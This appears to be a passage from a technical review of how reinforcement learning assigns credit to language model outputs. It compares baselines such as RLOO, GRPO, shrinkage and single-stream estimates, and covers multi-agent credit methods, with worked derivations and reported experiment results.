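The experiments with language models are small and measure reward on the tasks used for training. A team of four 600-million-parameter models answered ten science questions, with each model seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the whole team agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with the shared reward. When the reward depended only on individual correctness, the averages were closer, at 0.757 with COSAC and 0.738 with the shared reward. This fits the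 method's purpose, since credit for influencing others matters more when the team has to agree.

A second team of four models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short programs for ten tasks. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward, which Deshmukh and colleagues report as a 61% reduction in regret.

The result is fragile because one task accounts for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction in regret is 24%. COSAC won on four of the ten tasks, tied on two and lost on four. In 22 of the 30 paired runs, both methods ended with the same final reward, so they differed mostly in how quickly they reached it. COSAC also ran at four times its default learning rate to compensate for its smaller credits.

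### Tokens, grader calls and training results

How demanding real continuations are depends on the measure, and Chen and colleagues count generated tokens. They trained a Reasoner that plans and an Actor that solves, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every method had eight graded answers per problem. The two comparison methods generated eight complete runs, or 16 messages. C3 generated two plans and four solutions for each plan, or 10 messages. The four solutions were the continuations used to measure the plan's value, and C3 also compared them with each other. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per message, C3 used 120.0 million tokens in training, compared with 191.9 million for a method with a central critic and 213.6 million for a method that gives both agents the shared reward.

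The main C3 experiment used five training runs per method and limited each message to 512 tokens. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for the shared reward and 69.3% for the central critic. On the three other benchmarks, the differences between C3 and the shared reward were not statistically significant.

Much of the large gain on MATH500 may come from the 512-token limit, because the teams probably learned in part to fit a complete solution into that space. With 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5% and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Averaged over four benchmarks at that longer limit, the untrained team scored 63.0%, the central critic 64.2% and C3 65.3%, with one trained model per method. Training with the shared reward collapsed late in the run, though a copy saved before the collapse scored 89.0% on MATH500.

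Deshmukh and colleagues calculate that C3 needs $N \times K \times L$ additional reward evaluations for a batch of $N$ runs of $K$ agents, if it tries $L$ continuations for each message. With 12 runs, four agents and four continuations, as in their programming experiment, that would be 192 additional test runs per update. COSAC needs no additional evaluations, although its agents still have to write the continuations. When all methods had the same number of reward evaluations in the artificial problems, C3 had the highest regret at every team size, because it used evaluations on counterfactuals and made fewer updates. With ten agents, its regret was 0.273, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.102 for COSAC. With two agents, the shared reward had the lowest regret, at 0.116, compared with 0.125 for COSAC.

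Checking a mathematical answer with a program takes almost no compute compared with generating the solution, so the token count is the more relevant measure for such tasks. The number of grader calls matters more when the grader is a large model or when a reward requires a physical trial with a robot.

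## Group-mean and leave-one-out baselines

C3 compares a message with other messages that the same agent wrote from the same point. If that point is the prompt and the message is a complete response, this comparison gives RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. GRPO's baseline is the mean over the whole group, including the response that receives the credit. RLOO and GRPO both give every token of a response the same credit, and neither needs a critic.

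Leave-one-out baselines were in use before they were applied to language models. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) introduced VIMCO, a method for training probabilistic models with an objective computed from several samples at once. VIMCO gives each sample its own learning signal by replacing that sample's term in the objective with a quantity computed from the others. This adds no parameters and almost no computation, but it requires more than one sample per input. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) used the other samples for the same input as a baseline for REINFORCE, and trained a model to solve the Travelling Salesman Problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

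*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) applied the leave-one-out baseline to language models trained on human feedback, and the method became known as RLOO. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO. Liu et al. (2025) dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

### Why the two baselines differ only in scale

Suppose the model samples $G$ responses independently for one prompt, with returns $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The group mean and the leave-one-out mean for response $i$ are

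$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The group mean is a weighted average of the response's own return and the mean of the others, $\bar{R} = \frac{1}{G}R_i + \frac{G-1}{G}b_i$. Subtracting both sides from $R_i$ gives

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Including a response's own return therefore shrinks its credit by the factor $(G-1)/G$, which is 3/4 for a group of four and 15/16 for a group of sixteen. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so the update keeps its direction. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, call the group-mean estimator biased, and this shrinkage is the only bias. Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO and RLOO are equivalent in practice because the learning rate can absorb the factor, which requires all groups to be the same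 size. If some prompts have fewer responses, for example because some timed out, the group mean gives those prompts slightly less weight.

The same factor relates the biased and unbiased sample estimates of a covariance. The score has mean zero, so the gradient of the expected return equals the covariance between the return and the score. Han and Hu point out that RLOO computes the unbiased estimate of this covariance from the group, which divides by $G-1$. The group-mean version divides by $G$ instead.

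A group of four responses from the running example might contain two that take A and succeed, one that takes A and fails, and one that takes B and fails.

| Response | Return | Mean of the others | Leave-one-out credit | Group-mean credit | True advantage, first step | True advantage, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| A, succeeds | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
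| A, fails | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| B, fails | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The third response chose the better approach and executed it badly, but both steps get the same negative credit. It also gets the same credit as the fourth response, which chose the worse approach, because nothing in the returns distinguishes the two responses.

### Why the first step's credit is right on average

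With a fixed baseline of 0.5, the credit for choosing A averaged +0.3 over many responses, which is its true advantage. The leave-one-out mean varies from group to group, but its expected value is 0.5 regardless of this response, so the average credits are still +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With the group mean and four responses, the averages are +0.225 for A and −0.225 for B.

The second step's credit differs from its advantage even on average. After A, a success earns +0.5 and a failure −0.5, while the true advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. Both credits are 0.3 too high because the baseline estimates the value of the prompt, which is 0.5, and choosing A has already raised the value to 0.8. The excess is the same however the response continues, so it affects only the noise in the gradient and not its expected value.

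### Responses that share a prefix

Some of this averaging can happen within a single group. Suppose the three responses that take A use exactly the same tokens for their first step. The three first steps then have the same score, so the update depends only on the sum of their credits. If $S$ is the set of responses that share a step and $\bar{R}_S$ is their mean return, this sum is

$$\sum_{i \in S} (R_i - \bar{R}) = |S|\,(\bar{R}_S - \bar{R}).$$

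In the example, the mean return after A is 2/3 and the group mean is 1/2, so each copy of the step that takes A effectively receives a credit of +1/6, although one of the three responses that took A was penalised. The step that takes B receives −1/2.

A process reward model is a network trained to score individual steps of a response. GRPO has no such network, but it updates shared steps as if one had scored A at 2/3 and B at 0 and the algorithm had then subtracted 1/2 from each. In this sense, GRPO's centring acts as an implicit process reward model that scores each step by the average return of the responses that pass through it. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's action value.

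This reading only redescribes the ordinary update. The estimates are also poor in a small group, because the score for A comes from three responses and the score for B from one. Once responses diverge, each later step appears in only one response, and its implied score is that response's return. The baseline also doesn't depend on the shared prefix. The second steps after A get credits of +1/2, +1/2 and −1/2, whereas comparing them with the mean return after A would give +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3.

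### Leave-one-out credit as marginal contribution

The leave-one-out credit is also a difference reward. Treat the responses as a team whose reward is their mean return, and let the default action of each response be to leave the group. Removing response $i$ changes the team's reward from $\bar{R}$ to $b_i$, and the weighted average above gives

$$R_i - b_i = G\,(\bar{R} - b_i).$$

The credit is thus $G$ times the change in the group's mean score. Removing a successful response from the group of four lowers the mean from 1/2 to 1/3, a difference of 1/6, so the credit is 4 × 1/6 = +2/3.

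The mean can be replaced by another measure of how well a group did. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, use a general form that they attribute to Tang and colleagues. For a group value $f$ that depends on all the returns $r$, the gradient of its expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(f(r) - f(r_{-i})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big],$$

where $r_{-i}$ leaves out the return of response $i$. The second term is an admissible baseline because the other responses are independent of $y_i$. If $f$ is the mean, this is RLOO. Other choices of $f$ change the objective, and the credit then measures what a response adds to the group by that standard.

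**The best of several attempts.** Developers often count a problem as solved if any of a model's $K$ attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@K. Max@K extends this to returns other than 0 and 1 by taking the highest of the $K$ returns. For response $i$ in a group of more than $K$, Takashiro and colleagues derive a credit equal to the average best return over all sets of $K$ responses that contain $i$, minus the average over all sets of $K$ that do not. The table compares this credit with the ordinary leave-one-out credit in groups of four, using $K = 2$ and before multiplying by the constant factor $K$ in the gradient formula.

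| Successes in the group | Leave-one-out: success | Leave-one-out: failure | Pass@2: success | Pass@2: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1/3 | +1 | −1/3 |
| 2 | +2/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | +1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When three of four responses succeed, every pair contains at least one success, so no single response makes a difference to pass@2. Ordinary leave-one-out credit still penalises the one failure heavily.

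An earlier method, PKPO, measures how much a response improves on the best of $K-1$ others. Its gradient is unbiased, but its credits are never negative. In the group with two successes, the successes get +2/3 and the failures get 0. Subtracting the average credit of the other responses, as RLOO does with returns, can make credits negative but biases the gradient, because each of those credits was itself computed by comparison with response $i$. If the first success had failed, the credit of the second would have been 1 instead of 2/3. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recompute the other responses' credits without response $i$, so each calculation omits two responses. Subtracting this leave-two-out baseline gives exactly the pass@2 credits in the table.

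Simulations with known gradients confirmed the difference. The error of the leave-two-out estimator kept falling as the researchers averaged over more batches, while the error of the naive correction stayed roughly constant. They then trained two language models for $K = 2$ and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. PKPO is an informative comparison because it has the same objective but a different baseline. With 256 attempts per problem, the leave-two-out baseline improved the success rate over PKPO by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO was competitive when the models had only a few attempts. For the Llama model, a proxy for gradient variance was 77.4% lower than with PKPO at the end of training.

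Some tasks have several correct answers and require all of them. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that fails if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if the first disk and the processor fail. The task is to find every minimal cause, which is a set of faults that is sufficient to make the server fail and contains no unnecessary faults. A verifier returns only whether a proposed set is sufficient.

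If a set of faults is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it. Tsui and colleagues therefore measure the coverage of a group of proposals, which is the share of possible sets known from the proposals to be sufficient. They weight each set by the probability of drawing it at random when each fault is included with probability 0.7. A proposal's credit is the coverage the group would lose without it.

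If the group proposes {power}, {power, disk 1} and {disk 1, disk 2}, their credits are 0.21, 0 and 0.147. The second proposal gets no credit because {power} already covers it. Two identical proposals would also get no credit, because removing either one leaves the group's coverage unchanged.

Subtracting a group mean from ordinary returns does not have this effect. GRPO and RLOO compare the responses in a group, but their objective is the expected return of a single response. As Tsui and colleagues point out, a policy that always proposes the same correct answer is optimal for that objective. In their experiment, the policy had to find the minimal sets for eight logical formulas with 14 variables, which had an average of 18.1 such sets each. GRPO and RLOO, trained only to propose sufficient sets, found no minimal ones, because their proposals contained 12 variables on average. PPO with a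 size penalty found 1.3, and coverage credit found 12.1.

**Recombined programs.** In DecompRL, a model splits a programming problem into functions and writes several versions of each. With $k$ versions of each of $n$ functions, the versions combine into $k^n$ programs, and testing these takes much less computation than generating them separately. A function $f$ assigns a value to a set of rewards. The credit for one version of a function is $f$ of all the programs' rewards minus $f$ of the rewards from programs that do not contain that version.

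Suppose there are two functions with two versions each, only one of the four possible programs passes, and $f$ is the mean. The mean is 1/4. Removing either version used in the passing program would lower it to 0, so each of those versions gets +1/4. Removing either of the other two would raise it to 1/2, so each of those gets −1/4. Swapping one function while keeping the others is valid because the model writes each function from the plan alone, without seeing the rest. The two-token example with the fixed suffix lacked this independence.

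Decugis and colleagues do not use the maximum for $f$, since a version would then earn credit only if every passing program contained it. Their choice is a soft maximum,

$$f(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

which approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the maximum for small $\beta$. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and tested it on 279 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. With 5,000 generated tokens per problem, DecompRL solved 18% and GRPO 29%. With 500,000 tokens, DecompRL solved 48% and GRPO 44%. A model that wrote whole programs but was trained with the soft maximum solved 28% and 46% at the same two budgets. The set objective may therefore account for part of the gain at the larger budget, but DecompRL's poor result at the smaller one must come from elsewhere, most likely from writing functions without seeing the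 others.

### How well a group estimates the value of the prompt

With ordinary returns, the leave-one-out mean estimates a single number, the value of the prompt. If returns are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, each return has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of the $G-1$ other returns therefore has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{G-1}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and a group of four, the baseline's standard deviation is 0.29. A quarter of the time, the three other responses all have the same return, so the baseline is 0 or 1 even though the value is 0.5. A group of sixteen reduces the standard deviation to 0.13. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Variance* that even industrial training often uses sixteen or fewer responses per prompt, because generating them takes a lot of compute.

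If all the returns in a group are equal, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, every credit is zero under either baseline. The probability is 1/8 for a group of four in the running example, and 0.43 for a group of eight on a problem that the model solves one time in ten. Four failures therefore contribute nothing to the gradient for the first step, even if three of them took A and one took B.

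Groups with equal returns can be common. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in groups of eight. The share of responses in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. Dynamic sampling, one remedy, keeps generating responses until a prompt has at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ responses on average, or about 10 when $p = 0.1$ and 3 when $p = 0.5$.

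Groups with equal returns waste computation but do not bias the leave-one-out gradient, because the credits in the remaining groups are large enough to compensate. They also do not add noise beyond what the variance formula already includes. The leave-one-out credit has variance

$$p(1-p)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{G-1}\Big)$$

over all groups, including those in which every credit is zero. For groups of eight, this is 14% more than with the exact value as the baseline. Xu and Ding estimate that GRPO's variance is almost twice that of their own method when $p = 0.1$, but they reach this figure by multiplying the noise of the baseline by a separate factor for groups with equal returns. For plain centring, that counts the same groups twice. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the full comparison more complicated.

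### Using the other prompts in the batch

A training batch contains many prompts, and their average return helps estimate the value of each one. When a model solves half of all problems but the other three responses to a prompt all fail, the prompt's leave-one-out mean is 0, though its true value is probably higher. Zeng and colleagues therefore move each prompt's estimate part of the way towards the average of the other prompts, a technique called shrinkage. Charles Stein and Willard James showed in the 1950s and 1960s that shrinkage can improve joint estimates of several means, even unrelated ones.

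For response $j$ to prompt $i$, the shrinkage baseline is

$$b_i^j = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{\mu}_i^{-j} + \lambda\,\hat{\mu}_{-i},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i^{-j}$ is the leave-one-out mean and $\hat{\mu}_{-i}$ is the average return on all other prompts. With $n$ prompts and $m$ responses per prompt, the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the baseline is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}.$$

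Here $v$ is the average variance of the leave-one-out mean, and $s$ is the variance of the true values across prompts. Shrinkage is strong when each prompt has few responses or when all prompts are about equally hard.

Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with four responses each, and the model solves half of the prompts with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. Then $v = 0.16/3 \approx 0.053$ and $s = 0.09$, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.37. A leave-one-out mean of 1/3 becomes a baseline of 0.39, and the expected squared error falls from 0.053 to about 0.034. If all four responses to a prompt fail, the baseline is about 0.18, so each response gets a small negative credit, whereas RLOO would give none.

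Shrinkage biases the estimate for most individual prompts, since it pulls the estimates for easy and hard prompts towards the average. The gradient remains unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the response being credited. To ensure this, Zeng and colleagues also estimate $\lambda$ for each prompt using only the other prompts.

Experiments on several tasks compared shrinkage with RLOO. In the mathematics experiments, which used batches of 64 problems with four responses each, shrinkage raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by a relative 2.3% to 5.5%. The gains were 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles and about 4% on geometry problems with images. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human preferences won 56.7% of comparisons on one benchmark with shrinkage and 55.3% with RLOO.

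The most thorough comparison trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five random seeds per setting. The alternatives were the baselines of GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and REINFORCE++, and the average return on the other prompts alone.

| Responses per prompt | Shrinkage accuracy (%) | Best of the five alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.22 | 54.82 |
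| 4 | 57.33 | 56.47 |
| 8 | 58.93 | 58.31 |

Shrinkage performed best in every setting, but by less than one percentage point. As the formula for $\lambda^*$ predicts, RLOO and GRPO did relatively well with eight responses per prompt, while the methods that average over the whole batch did relatively well with two.

Zeng and colleagues also report that shrinkage lowered gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training runs. A better baseline alone is unlikely to explain the 67.1% reduction. If the size of a response's score is unrelated to its return, errors in the leave-one-out mean account for $1/m$ of the credit's variance, where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt. Even a perfect estimate of each prompt's value could therefore remove only a quarter of the variance with four responses, or half with two. Zeng and colleagues measured these variances during separate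 training runs, so differences between the resulting policies may have contributed.

### Replacing the group with a running estimate

Training usually revisits the same prompts many times, so earlier responses can also help estimate a prompt's value. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) stores an estimate for every prompt and samples only one response per prompt in each update. The credit is the return minus the stored estimate. SPO updates the estimate only after computing the credit, so the baseline does not depend on the current response.

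The estimate $\hat{v}$ is a proportion of successes in which older results count less. The algorithm keeps a discounted count of successes, $\alpha$, and one of failures, $\beta$. After a new return $r$ of 0 or 1, it computes

$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho$ determines how quickly the weight of old results decays. It is smaller if the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt, because old results are then less informative about its current ability. Xu and Ding keep $\rho$ between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of about 8 to 25 responses. If both counts are 4 and $\rho$ is 0.875, a success receives a credit of +0.5 and then raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.5625.

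This estimate can draw on more responses than a group of eight, but some of them come from older versions of the policy. It also needs a starting value, which Xu and Ding get by generating eight responses to every training prompt beforehand. When they skipped this step, training was unstable at first and ended with lower accuracy. The method helps little if each prompt appears only once.

In the main experiment, Xu and Ding trained the Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. GRPO and SPO both generated 2,048 responses per round. GRPO used 256 prompts with eight responses each, and SPO used 2,048 prompts with one each. The table gives averages over five mathematics competitions with 32 responses per problem.

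| Method | Accuracy of a single response (%) | Accuracy of the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GRPO | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| SPO | 56.0 | 63.8 |

SPO clearly outperforms GRPO only when accuracy is measured on the most common answer. In single-response accuracy, which both methods train for, they differ by 0.3 points. On AIME 24, one of the five competitions, GRPO's single-response accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

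The experiment also does not isolate the baseline's effect, because SPO covers eight times as many prompts per round, rescales credits across the whole batch, and selects prompts of intermediate difficulty more often. In a smaller but more direct test, Xu and Ding removed the running estimate and kept the rescaling, and accuracy on AIME 25 fell sharply. This shows that SPO needs a baseline for each prompt, but not that a running estimate is better than a group mean.

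SPO has a practical advantage when responses take very different amounts of time, as they do when a model uses tools over many turns. With groups, the system cannot compute credits until the slowest response in the group has finished. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, collecting 24 responses took 486 seconds with groups of eight and 112 seconds without groups. In both cases, the system started 48 responses and kept those that finished first. The simulation does not measure the bias that this selection can introduce. The fastest responses are not a random sample from the policy, and if slow responses succeed more or less often than fast ones, discarding them biases the gradient whatever the baseline.

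## When the baseline changes what is learned

The proof that a baseline does not bias the policy gradient assumes that the baseline is independent of the current choice and that the policy being trained generated the text. It covers only subtraction, not rescaling. Common training methods break these assumptions or add rescaling, and some end up optimising something other than the expected return.

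### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO subtracts the group mean from each return and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's returns. Suppose returns are 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt with probability $p$. In a very large group, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so it moves outside the expectation:

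$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The last step uses the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With very large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$.

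Real groups are small, which changes the weights considerably. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of any size. The update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the mean score of the successes and the mean score of the failures, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's returns. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the factor is $\sigma^2$. With the division, averaging over all possible groups gives each prompt's gradient a weight of $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the prompt's success probability.

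| Success probability | Weight with very large groups | Weight with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.02 | 7.14 | 2.57 |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, every prompt has the same weight. With it, a prompt the model solves 2% of the time counts 3.6 times as much as one it solves half the time in very large groups, but only 1.4 times as much in groups of eight. About 85% of the harder prompt's groups of eight contain only failures and contribute nothing. In groups of size $G$, a prompt's weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for groups of eight, however hard the prompt is. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the model solves 5% of the time needs 69 responses to reach 95% of its large-group gradient, while one it solves half the time needs 11.

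*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with binary rewards, GRPO still maximises an increasing function of the success probability at any group size. For a single prompt, the best policy is therefore the same with or without division by the standard deviation. The division matters when prompts share parameters and compete. With very large groups, GRPO's objective increases when one prompt's success probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and another's falls from 0.50 to 0.47, even though average accuracy drops.

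Liu et al. introduced Dr. GRPO partly because of this effect, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. The weights are symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 98% of the time gets the same boost as one it solves 2% of the time. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that the division raised the share of the gradient due to very easy or very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

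One argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it puts all prompts on the same scale. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the standardised credit has a mean square of 1 whatever the success probability $p$. The mean square of the centred return is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.02 at $p = 0.02$.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes hard prompts improve faster. If one parameter sets the log-odds of success, the gradient of $p$ is 0.0196 at $p = 0.02$, and the division raises it to 0.14. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 artificial prompts of this kind, GRPO improved the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation contained no language model, so it is evidence about speed but not about what happens when prompts share a network and improving one can worsen another.

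### Random outcomes and overconfidence

The division can do more damage when the outcome is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event and rewarded them with the log-likelihood they assigned to what happened. All predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on it.

Suppose an event has probability 0.8 and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward for predicting 0.9 is 0.12 higher than the reward for 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.69 lower if it does not. On average it is about 0.04 lower, so plain centring correctly favours 0.8. But in a group of two unequal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation always makes the credits +1 and −1. The prediction of 0.9 then gets +1 four times in five and −1 once in five, an average of +0.6. Training favours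 the overconfident prediction because the division has removed the extra penalty for being confidently wrong.

In an artificial task with 20 categories of question, GRPO trained the model to predict the lowest available probability for every category whose true probability was below 0.5, and the highest for every category above it. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for RLOO and for GRPO without the division. When Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, the gap was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 hardly differed in either experiment, so counting only correct answers would not have revealed the problem.

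### Is the group mean biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, report a bias that appears even without the division. Their theorem fixes a prompt and a policy and assumes at least two independent responses, each with return 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $0 < p < 1$. It compares the estimate $\hat{A}_i = R_i - \bar{R}$ with $A_i = R_i - p$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the event that the group contains at least one success and at least one failure. Then

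$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_i - A_i \mid \mathcal{S}] \;\begin{cases} < 0 & \text{if } p < 1/2,\\ = 0 & \text{if } p = 1/2,\\ > 0 & \text{if } p > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

The response's own return cancels from the difference, leaving $p - \bar{R}$, so the theorem is about the group mean. Groups that contain only failures have a mean of 0 and are common for hard prompts, so excluding them raises the average group mean. With $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, 57% of groups are mixed and their average mean is 0.176, which gives an average error of −0.076. Over all groups, the average error is exactly zero, as Yang and colleagues state.

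The conditional error does not turn the gradient in a wrong direction. Groups with equal returns contribute zero to the centred gradient $g$, so $\mathbb{E}[g] = P(\mathcal{S})\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \mathcal{S}]$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \mathcal{S}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\mathcal{S})}.$$

For a fixed prompt and responses from the current policy, mixed groups therefore give a longer gradient in the same direction, 1.76 times as long at $p = 0.1$ with groups of eight. Yang and colleagues stress that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit, and in this example a success in a mixed group gets +0.79 on average instead of +0.90. Almost all of that shortfall is the factor of 7/8 from including a response's own return in the baseline. Failures in mixed groups get −0.17 on average instead of −0.10, so the algorithm penalises them too much.

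The factor of 1.76 matters only if the system regenerates whole groups for the same prompt until one is mixed. Very hard and very easy prompts then gain weight relative to prompts at $p = 0.5$, where the factor is 1.01. If the system instead skips the prompt and fills the batch with others, hard prompts appear less often by the same factor that increases their gradient, so the relative weights do not change.

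Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) as a correction. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's overall accuracy and multiplies each credit by $e^{|\bar{R}-C|}$ or $e^{-|\bar{R}-C|}$, apart from a scaling constant. Successes get the larger factor and failures the smaller one when the group mean $\bar{R}$ is below $C$, and the assignment is reversed when it is above. With $C = 0.5$ and one success in eight, the success's credit rises from 0.875 to 1.27 and each failure's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086.

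With binary returns and a scaling constant of 1, the formula is on average another way of weighting prompts. For groups of eight and $C = 0.5$, it increases the expected gradient by 29% at $p = 0.1$, 1% at $p = 0.5$ and 29% at $p = 0.9$. The gradient grows at $p = 0.9$ because a larger penalty for rare failures also pushes the success probability up. This increase fits poorly with the stated aim of reducing the exploitation of easy prompts.

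The method nevertheless did well in experiments. Yang and colleagues added it to GRPO and two variants, GSPO and DAPO, and trained three models with each. The table gives the GRPO results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics: GRPO | Mathematics: with HA-DW | Programming: GRPO | Programming: with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
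| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

HA-DW raised every average for all three algorithms, and only three of the 63 individual benchmark scores fell. These gains are evidence that the reweighting helps, but they do not show that a biased baseline was limiting GRPO's performance. A fair test of that explanation would compare HA-DW with other weightings that favour the same prompts. On the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave mathematics averages between 47.8 and 48.1, so more than half of the gain did not depend on tracking the model's accuracy.

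### Responses from a different policy

Baselines can also change the objective when a different policy generated the text and the implementation caps the importance ratios. For example, a model might choose between two tokens, x and y, with one parameter setting the log-odds of x. The sampling policy picks x with probability 0.5, the current policy would pick it with probability 0.8, and the cap is 1.2.

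| Token | Sampling probability | Current probability | Ratio | Capped ratio | Score | Capped ratio × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.24 |
| y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 |

The average weighted score under the sampling policy is $0.5 \times 0.24 - 0.5 \times 0.32 = -0.04$. With the uncapped ratio, x's weighted score would be 0.32 and the average would be 0.

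If both tokens lead to a return of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the expected update without a baseline is −0.04. A baseline of 0.5 halves this to −0.02, and a baseline of 1 removes it, so the constant chosen as the baseline is now part of the objective.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift. Without importance weights, the expected update at a prefix is

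$$\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s),$$

where $q$ is the sampling policy, $s$ is the score and $\bar{s}$ is its mean under $q$. Only the covariance depends on which token led to which return. The first term is drift, and when the average return is positive, it pulls the trained policy towards the sampling policy. That would be harmless if the sampling policy were fixed. In practice it is a slightly inaccurate copy of the trained policy that the system keeps refreshing, so the errors can accumulate.

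Marek and Ryabinin tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles while slightly perturbing the weights of the copy that generated the responses. Training was most stable with group-centred returns and least stable with returns of 1 and 0. Without the perturbation, these two kinds of return would have had the same expected gradient up to a constant factor.

Group centring reduces drift, and Han and Hu prove that it removes drift when the implementation applies one ratio to the whole response. The mean weighted score is then constant for the prompt, and it cancels because the centred returns in a group sum to zero. With a separate ratio for each token, the mean weighted score varies with the prefix and does not cancel, so some drift can remain.

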